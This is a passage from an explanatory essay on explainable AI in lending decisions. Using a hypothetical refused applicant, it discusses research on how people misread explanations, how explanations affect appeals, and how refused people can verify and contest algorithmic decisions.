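None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. The conditional version raised the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence by 58%. The explanation in the last row is an attribution that uses a counterfactual as its reference case, so its results are not evidence about counterfactual explanations.

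The paper warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Participants were much more likely to be wrong when the model's score was wrong. They may have followed the model, or the same cases may have been hard for both. The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate gains or losses. Still, if Ana asks for a human review and the officer sees a SHAP chart, the officer's confidence is poor evidence that the review was good.

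Technical measures did not predict which explanations people would prefer. Higher scores for faithfulness or stability were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

### Answers to questions nobody explained

People who understand what an explanation shows may also infer things it doesn't show. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The participants saw three explanations of why an invented applicant, Alex, had scored only 31 for a higher credit limit: a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, which show how the score changes as one feature varies. After each explanation, the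 researchers asked the same four questions, though no single explanation contained enough information to answer all four.

| Question | Attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features mattered most? | answerable | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Did this feature help or hurt Alex? | answerable | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Would a higher value raise the score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | answerable |
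| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 of 9 | answerable | answerable |

The numbers count the people who drew a conclusion the explanation did not support. Nearly all the misreadings of counterfactuals concerned causes. Seven people assumed that the features in the smallest successful change were the main reasons for the score. With attributions, people drew the wrong conclusion about what to do next, because they took a negative share to mean that the feature should go up.

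Both mistakes could mislead Ana. If the bank tells her only that savings of 7.5 would have been enough, she may conclude that low savings were the main problem and never check the missed payment. If it sends her an attribution with Cem as the reference case, her savings get a share of +4. She may then think she has saved enough, although saving more would get her the loan.

Nine interviews can reveal kinds of misreading but not how common they are. They also give no reason to call either format better overall, since each left people guessing about what the other shows. Providing both did not reliably solve this. When participants saw all three explanations side by side, they tended to pick a favourite and use it for every question. One participant, who had ranked the features by the shape of the ICE curves, took the attribution's similar ranking as proof that this method was valid. A chatbot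 that answered questions by supplying the right explanation didn't reliably correct the mistakes either, because it never pointed them out.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first explains why the current explanation can't answer a question and then supplies one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either attributions or ICE curves. Some had no chatbot, some had a version that only explained these limits, and some had the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without help. The correct answer to six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

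| Help during practice | Unanswerable questions recognised, attributions | Unanswerable questions recognised, ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits explained | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Limits explained and the missing answer supplied | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants with a chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, with accuracy for attributions rising from 67.6% to 80.4% with the full version. They had therefore learned to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not just to choose "cannot tell" more often. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study, so some of the gain may come from the extra practice. The online study did not include counterfactuals.

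More than three quarters of the questions people typed were about things the explanation did not cover. Among people who saw attributions, the most common question was what the applicant could change. A refusal letter that contains only an attribution is therefore likely to leave the reader with that question, and many readers will answer it wrongly on their own.

### Explanations and the willingness to appeal

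Explanations can also change whether people challenge a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, a second read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

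On a scale from 1 to 7, confidence in the process's reliability rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who had read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who had read how it reached its recommendation. Both figures are still above the middle of the scale.

The researchers attribute the rise in trust to a stronger sense that the procedure was fair. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Respect matters even when it doesn't change the outcome, and someone whose case was decided correctly may be spared a costly and hopeless appeal. But a court can treat people respectfully and still get their cases wrong. A general description of how an AI works reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation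 did, even though such a description contains nothing about the merits of a particular ruling.

The reported design did not compare correct rulings with wrong ones, so it can't show whether people became less willing to appeal wrong rulings. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and every appeal against a wrong refusal succeeds. The table compares three letters, using invented appeal rates.

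| Letter | Appeals against wrong refusals | Appeals against correct refusals | Errors left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation; 40% of everyone appeals | 40 | 360 | 60 |
| Reassuring explanation; 30% of everyone appeals | 30 | 270 | 70 |
| Explanation people can check; 60% of the wrongly refused appeal and 20% of the others | 60 | 180 | 40 |

The second and third letters both reduce the number of appeals, but the second leaves more errors standing than no explanation would. A bank that counts only appeals would see both letters as successes. The quantity to watch is the difference between the two appeal rates:

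discrimination = appeal rate among wrong decisions − appeal rate among correct decisions

It is zero for the first two letters and 40 percentage points for the third.

Participants also have nothing at stake in an imagined ruling. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how AI in the justice system has been evaluated, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK affected the people whose own cases went through them. How explanations affect real appeals there is unknown.

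### Two letters to Ana

A bank could send Ana the following letter without including a single wrong number.

> Thank you for your application. Our advanced AI system assesses every customer consistently, using methods that experts have tested thoroughly. Unfortunately, we cannot offer you a loan at this time. The main factors in your result were savings (−19.5), missed payments (−12.5) and income (−10). With savings of 7,500 euros, your application would have succeeded. We hope this helps you to understand our decision.

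The first paragraph may raise her trust, but she can't check anything in it. The three numbers come from a comparison with Bo that the letter leaves out, and she could easily read them as instructions. She could also take the sentence about savings as the main reason for the refusal. The figure of 7,500 euros leaves her no margin. The letter doesn't show which figures the bank used or how to object to them.

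A better letter separates the record, the reasons and the advice.

> We have refused your loan application. A computer program made this decision, and no employee reviewed it.
>
> **Please check the details we used**
>
> Your yearly income is 30,000 euros. Your savings are 4,000 euros. You missed a payment on 3 September 2026.
>
> **How we calculated your score**
>
> You needed 40 points and scored 18.
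>
> | Detail | Rule | Your points |
> |---|---|---|
> | Income | 1 point per 1,000 euros | 30 |
> | Savings | 2 points per 1,000 euros | 8 |
> | Payment missed in the last year | minus 20 if savings are below 5,000 euros, otherwise minus 5 | −20 |
>
> We deduct more when savings are low because, among our past borrowers with a missed payment, 24 in 100 with savings below 5,000 euros failed to repay, compared with 8 in 100 of the others.
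>
> **What would get you a loan**
>
> The points above explain our decision, but they do not show which change would be easiest for you. Until 31 December 2027, we will approve a new application for the same loan in either of these cases:
>
> - You have an income of at least 29,000 euros and savings of at least 8,000 euros.
> - You apply after 3 September 2027, have missed no payment in the previous year, and have an income of at least 29,000 euros and savings of at least 5,500 euros.
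>
> Other combinations are possible. These examples are not the reasons for our refusal.
>
> **If you disagree**
>
> You can tell us that a detail is wrong or that you think a rule is unfair. An employee with the power to change the decision will review it. You do not have to make any of the changes above first.

The separate headings and the two warnings follow from the misreadings that Xuan and colleagues found. Each warning is next to the information it refers to because explaining a limit worked better when people also got the missing answer. An Explanation Card would supply the kind of margins given in the advice.

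The letter includes the sentence about past borrowers because describing the rule doesn't justify it. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that people need justifications as well as descriptions, and that justifications affect whether people accept or contest a decision. This is a position paper, so the effect on real applicants remains to be tested. The repayment figures in the letter are invented. A real bank without such figures should reconsider the rule before rewriting the letter.

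A bank with hundreds of features could not print its whole formula, but it could list the features that counted most, name the group it compared the applicant with, and present its reasons separately from its advice.

### Trying the letter out

The better letter could also fail, because its openness might make people feel respected and therefore less inclined to look for mistakes. To test this, the bank could give each volunteer a folder of Ana's bank statements and one of the two letters, chosen at random. In half of the folders, the statements would show savings of 8,000 euros, so the figure of 4,000 euros used to refuse her would be wrong.

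The volunteers would then answer questions with known answers. One could be whether the bank would approve Ana with an income of 28,000 euros, savings of 8,000 and the missed payment still on file. It would not, because she would score 39. Another could be whether higher savings would get her a lower interest rate, which nobody can tell from either letter. Finally, the volunteers would decide whether to ask for a review, and the bank would compare how often they asked when the records were correct and when they were incorrect.

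The test doesn't have to be large. If 40% of people noticed the wrong figure with the first letter and 60% with the second, about 95 people with the faulty record per letter would give the bank an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 is the constant for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more people. For a rise from 40% to 50%, the bank would need about 385 people per letter.

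## Verifying an explanation and contesting a decision

The bank decides what to include in the letter explaining why it refused Ana. If it refused her because of an error, a full explanation could lead to a reversed decision, a fine or a lawsuit. Ana therefore needs a way to check what the bank tells her and evidence that would oblige it to change its decision.

### Explanations from an opponent

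Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a setting cooperative when the people who give and receive an explanation want the same thing, as when developers look for faults in their own model. A setting is adversarial when their interests conflict, as when a bank explains a refusal to a customer who may use the explanation against it. Repeated dealings can keep an explainer honest, because people lose trust in an explainer they catch lying. An applicant who deals with a lender only once can't apply that pressure.

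Researchers have shown that companies can deliberately produce misleading explanations. A bank can achieve a similar result with less risk to itself by choosing among true ones. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every applicant when they used a common type of black-box model on German credit data with 20 features. The available counterfactuals also depend on the model. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a model made of decision trees also worked for logistic regression. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature and a random forest had none, although both models had similarly low error rates.

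Barocas and colleagues point out that even the format of an explanation is a choice. A list of principal reasons usually includes the features on which an applicant falls furthest behind other people, while a counterfactual tends to include those on which the applicant falls just short. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call it "explanation hacking" when a decision maker picks the explanation that serves its own interests. Faithfulness tests can't detect this, because every statement in the explanation may be true.

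### What outsiders can check

Refused applicants or a consumer group could collect refusal letters and compare the explanations with the decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many cases this takes. Their auditor receives the model's decision and an explanation for each person in a random sample, but can't choose whom to ask about. Each explanation consists of a region around the person and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions inside it. An anchor's conditions define the region, and its rule is that everyone inside gets the same decision.

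To check an explanation, the auditor needs other people who fall inside its region:

people inside the region ≈ sample size × share of the population inside the region

Suppose 5% of the bank's applicants meet the conditions of Ana's anchor: a missed payment, savings below 5 and an income below 50. A sample of 2,000 applicants then contains about 100 who meet them, and a single approval among those 100 would show that the anchor does not guarantee refusal. If only one applicant in 100,000 met these conditions, the auditor would need 10 million applications to find 100.

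Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the sample an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people in the smallest region. They also construct models for which an auditor who combines a few observations from each of many regions learns nothing about whether the explanations are accurate.

The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when a model has many features. In one example, the population lies on three spheres, one inside another, and the model gives the middle sphere a different decision from the other two. Any straight-line explanation for a person on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is less than one person in a billion.

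This example is artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check anchors on tables with few features. Their analysis doesn't cover SHAP, which has no clear region. They also treat the check as a minimum, since an explanation can match the model and still mislead.

A regulator that can choose inputs is in a better position, because it can invent applicants inside any region and query the model about them, provided it knows which invented applicants are realistic. Bordt and colleagues argue that such a regulator should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates between groups in its own dataset. Even with the source code and training data, the regulator could not determine which of several consistent explanations is correct.

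This is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, but Bordt and colleagues go too far when they conclude that explanations become useless once someone can query the model. Ana can't query it, and a regulator who can is able to check whether the bank's letters to people like her are true.

### When a decision is wrong

People need more than an explanation to contest a decision. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, which included contestability as a principle. Submitters disagreed about what contestability is but agreed that it should protect individuals. Lyons and colleagues add that people need a way to lodge a challenge and a process for reviewing it.

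Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, concentrate on the evidence that should make a decision maker reverse a decision. They define two ways in which a decision can be wrong:

- It is *normatively contestable* if it does not match the facts the decision maker cares about, as when a bank refuses someone who would have repaid.
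- It is *epistemically contestable* if it differs from the decision that the person's true features warrant, given the true probability of repayment for people with those features and the minimum probability the bank requires.

Suppose the bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, and it refuses someone whose true chance is 70% but who would have repaid. The bank made no factual error, since 70% is below its minimum, but people can still dispute whether it should have refused. By setting a minimum, the bank accepts that it will refuse some people who would have repaid.

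Both definitions hold the bank to its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues see this as an advantage because people settle most disputes by negotiation, and a bank has a reason to give way if it has departed from its own principles. They set aside ethical objections to the standards themselves. Ana's complaint that the bank quadruples the penalty for people with little money could be such an objection, if low savings do predict default.

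| Evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| A LIME coefficient with an implausible sign | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar |
| A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb | The decision is wrong for someone similar |
| Equally good models that disagree about the person | A minimum chance that a model chosen in this way decides the case wrongly |
| Wrong data about the person | The decision is wrong given the true data |
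| Relevant evidence that the model left out | The decision is wrong given all the evidence |

### An error somewhere nearby

People often judge explanations by rules of thumb, such as that similar applicants should get the same decision. For example, a bank might refuse a loan to someone with an income of 48, savings of 4.9 and a missed payment, who scores 37.8, while a counterfactual shows that savings of 5 would have raised the score to 53 and led to approval. If two such similar people deserve the same decision, the bank must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval. The rule may also be wrong here, as it would be for two applicants aged 17 and 18, only one of whom is old enough to sign a contract.

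A LIME explanation proves even less about whether a decision was wrong. Suppose the line LIME fits shows that a higher income lowers the estimated chance of repayment, when in fact income only helps. If the line fits the model well enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some similar applicant. But that error may not change the decision. If the model estimates 30% when the true chance is 40%, a bank that requires 80% would reject the applicant either way.

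Anchors can conflict with rules about sufficient reasons. Suppose ten years of punctual payments are sufficient grounds for a loan, while an anchor with 98% precision predicts refusal for everyone in a certain district. If more than 2% of nearby applicants live in that district and have ten years of punctual payments, the bank must be wrongly refusing some of them. The argument for weak evidence is less convincing here. An applicant with that payment record can show that the refusal was wrong, although the proof comes from the rule rather than the anchor.

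Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn a decision, while Huang and Grote ask only what should start a review. A model error on a similar case might meet this lower standard. However, most models make errors somewhere, so a bank that reviewed every refusal resembling a case the model got wrong would have to review nearly all of them.

### Equally good models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity, the disagreement of equally accurate models about one case, gives a person a stronger argument. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 models by the same procedure, changing only choices such as the random starting point, and that 30 would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse. If approval is the right decision, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is right, 30 are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a formula:

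chance that a randomly chosen model decides wrongly ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

It assumes that the person's data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used. They want banks to calculate these shares from a random sample of plausible models and report them to each person.

The formula gives the error rate of the bank's procedure before the bank has picked a model, not the probability that a particular refusal was wrong. If refusal is the right decision, all 70 models that refuse are correct. The shares therefore don't show which decision is right, but they do show that chance played a large part in the outcome, which is a good reason for a human to look at the case.

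This argument would not help Ana if the only alternative were the second loan model, which raises the savings limit for the higher penalty from 5 to 8, because both models refuse her. She would have a much better case with savings of 7.5, because only one of the two models would refuse her.

### Wrong data

An error in the record can overturn a decision if correcting it changes the outcome. Correcting Ana's savings to 8 would raise her score to 41, enough for approval, and the bank could then defend its refusal only by questioning the model it relies on. Removing a wrongly recorded missed payment would leave her score at 38, so the refusal would stand.

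Counterfactuals reveal such errors only by luck. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank turns down her mortgage because it recorded her debts or income incorrectly. She would notice the mistake if a counterfactual named a debt-to-income ratio that she already meets, but the bank might send her one about something else. Similarly, Ana would notice an error if she were told to have savings of 7.5 when she really had 8, but not if she were told to earn 52. Huang and Grote conclude that it is easier and more reliable for the bank to show people their records and ask whether they are correct.

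A person has to know who holds a record before she can check it. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026), a note on a research website, describes an Italian case in which an employee of Poste Italiane applied for a loan through a portal and Deutsche Bank refused it. According to the bank, applicants learn only the outcome, through Poste, and do not see the credit analysis. In October 2026 the Italian data protection authority fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000, partly because their privacy notices failed to name each other as recipients of the applicant's data. The authority did not find that the decision was automated, but the same problem arises with automated decisions, because an applicant who knows only about the intermediary will send her request to a company that did not make the decision.

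### Evidence the model never saw

A model uses only the features its developers chose. Suppose Ana missed her payment because a payroll failure at her employer delayed everyone's wages by two weeks. Her record is correct, and the bank applied its formula properly, but a sensible loan officer would take the payroll failure into account. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information *overruling evidence* if it would change the decision. They justify its use by the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1947. The principle requires people to base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

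They also argue that using more features never makes decisions wrong more often on average, provided the probabilities are exact. This is true for a bank that approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, but not for every stricter bank. Suppose a bank requires a 90% chance of repayment and approves 100 people who each have a 92% chance, so about eight default. New evidence then splits them into 50 people with a 99% chance and 50 with an 85% chance. The bank now refuses the second 50, although about 42 of them would have repaid. It makes more wrong decisions in total but fewer bad loans, which is the aim of its strict requirement. Extra evidence therefore helps the bank meet its own aims, but it doesn't always help applicants.

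None of the bank's models includes payroll failures, so Ana would have to argue that this payroll failure changes her chance of repaying. A counterfactual can help her decide which evidence to bring. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often lack iron, which can cause fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, the model would not have predicted a high risk" shows him which pattern to dispute, but he can use it only if he knows about diet, iron and his own illness.

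Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the person and the decision maker both want the correct decision. They do not say who should supply the evidence or mediate when the decision maker would rather not find its mistake. In the adversarial settings that Bordt and colleagues describe, the bank holds the records and the alternative models. Unless the law requires the bank to disclose them, Ana can produce only the evidence that the model was never given.

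### Had I been of another group

Complaints about discrimination are often counterfactuals: "If I had been white, you would have interviewed me." Huang and Grote consider this strong grounds for a challenge, because it shows that a feature the employer should not have used changed the decision. The complaint is also about one person. A model can accept equal shares of two groups and still treat an individual differently because of race, and one such case doesn't prove that the model harms the whole group.

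This counterfactual is rarely the smallest change. In Huang and Grote's example, Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, or if he had been white. An employer that reports only the smallest change will mention experience but not race. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require the explanation that best shows why the decision was made. Huang and Grote object that a decision can be discriminatory even if race was not the main reason for it, so Kenji should be free to rely on the larger change.

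A counterfactual sometimes supports only part of the case against a decision. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs that required a personality test. To show discrimination, Behm needed to establish that a better test result would have led to an interview, that the illness had caused the poor result, and that the illness had little or no bearing on the work. Querying the model could prove only the first point.

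The search takes longer when attributes must be changed in combination. Suppose a model with a pass mark of 40 gives 10 extra points to white men only, and a Black woman scores 32. Changing only her race or only her sex leaves the score at 32, but changing both raises it to 42. If each attribute has two possible values, testing every combination takes three tests for two attributes and 31 for five.

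Proxies are even harder to contest. Suppose the bank deducts points for Ana's district, where most residents belong to one ethnic group, but doesn't record ethnicity. Nobody can then query the model with a different ethnicity for Ana. Changing her district would reveal the deduction, but the bank could reply that the district predicts repayment. Ana would need evidence about who lives there and whether the bank has a legitimate reason to use the district.

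Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, question whether counterfactual claims about race make sense. They discuss Nora, a Latina woman who is refused a loan, and the claim that the lender would have approved her if she had not been Latina. Evaluating this claim requires deciding what race is and what else about Nora would have been different. If race partly depends on how society has treated a person, it is unclear what it would mean for Nora to have a different race but an identical life.

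The answer also depends on which imagined situations count as similar to the real one. If only Nora's race differs, she still earns $40,000 and the lender may still refuse her. If she also grew up in a richer neighbourhood, she might earn $60,000 and get the loan. Both situations resemble the real one in some respects, so people can reach opposite conclusions about the same claim. The same problem affects *counterfactual fairness*, a standard Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. It requires a model to make the same decision about a person as it would have made had they belonged to another group.

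The objection matters less for a narrow query. If the lender's file has an entry for race, an auditor can change that entry alone and run the model again, without needing a theory of race. But this test shows only whether the model uses the entry directly. It doesn't show whether Nora's income is lower because of earlier discrimination, and the objection is serious for that question. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask people who use such counterfactuals to state their assumptions and value judgements openly.

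### Letting people run their own queries

Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to submit a limited number of altered applications themselves. This would make it harder for the bank to avoid scrutiny by giving a convenient explanation. Ana could try savings of 5, discover the higher penalty that most explanations leave out, and ask a regulator to examine it.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, works out a similar right in more detail. A refused person could request access within 30 days and run up to 50 queries on the version of the model that made the decision. One example is Maria, who is 58 and scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Any of the following results would give her grounds for an appeal:

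- A change reverses the outcome.
- A change moves her by more than 15 percentile points in the ranking.
- A change moves her by more than 5 percentile points when she is close to the pass mark.
- At least three changes have effects that match a known pattern of discrimination.

These criteria apply to changes that should make no difference, such as a new name or an equivalent phrase. Regulators would define which kinds of change are permitted. If Ana reverses her refusal by entering savings of 8, that proves nothing unless she really has 8. The employer or bank could also defend a difference by giving a legitimate reason for it.

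To support the proposal, Stewart examined 168 legal disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among the resolved cases, challengers who had obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those without it succeeded in one of 11. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, an official finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Among challengers with evidence, those who also received a detailed explanation did no better than those who received none. The four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

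Stewart acknowledges that the figures don't show that access causes success. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and a judge may order disclosure because a case already looks strong. One person classified all the cases, and the number of resolved cases without evidence is 11 in one table and 13 in another. Stewart also counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier when the case is good. Six challengers to online platforms had full access but still lost because American law shields platforms from liability. The stronger argument for the right is that people should not lose because they never had a chance to test the decision.

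Banks mainly object that queries reveal the model. With her own result and four queries that return scores, Ana could work out nearly all of the loan formula. Starting each time from her real application, she would raise her income by one thousand, lower her savings by one thousand, raise her savings by one thousand, and remove the missed payment. A limit of 50 queries would therefore not protect a formula this small. It would better protect a model with hundreds of features, but 1,000 refused applicants who pooled their results would have 50,000 queries. The bank could return only "approve" or "refuse", but this would hide the jump in her score that Ana needs to see.

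Privacy is another reason to limit queries. Huang and Grote note that answers can reveal sensitive information, and that techniques for preventing this work only if the number of queries is small. The right limit depends on what is at stake, so a refused mortgage could justify more queries than a refused store card.

Applicants may use what they learn to game the model, and Huang and Grote worry that privileged people are better placed to do so. Stewart replies that testers have checked landlords for discrimination under American fair housing law since 1968, despite similar fears. Companies can also cheat by recognising test queries and answering them more fairly than real applications. To counter this, Stewart proposes surprise audits with unusual changes, records that show whether the company processed tests differently, and penalties.

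Stewart points to the American right to dispute errors in credit records as a guide to costs. About 4% of 200 million consumers use it each year, and each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle, for a total of $40 million to $80 million a year. Testing a model would probably cost more per case, because someone has to judge whether a difference was legitimate. Many people would also need help choosing their queries. Stewart suggests standard sets of tests that cover the usual protected characteristics in 10 to 15 queries, along with publicly funded testing services.

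Huang and Grote propose providing case workers who have legal and statistical knowledge, as Kate Vredenburgh has also suggested. They compare a case worker to a doctor who asks the question that reveals why a patient has headaches. Without help, Ana might use her queries to test changes to her income and never try savings of 5. A case worker who had seen many refusals from the same bank could tell her to start with savings.
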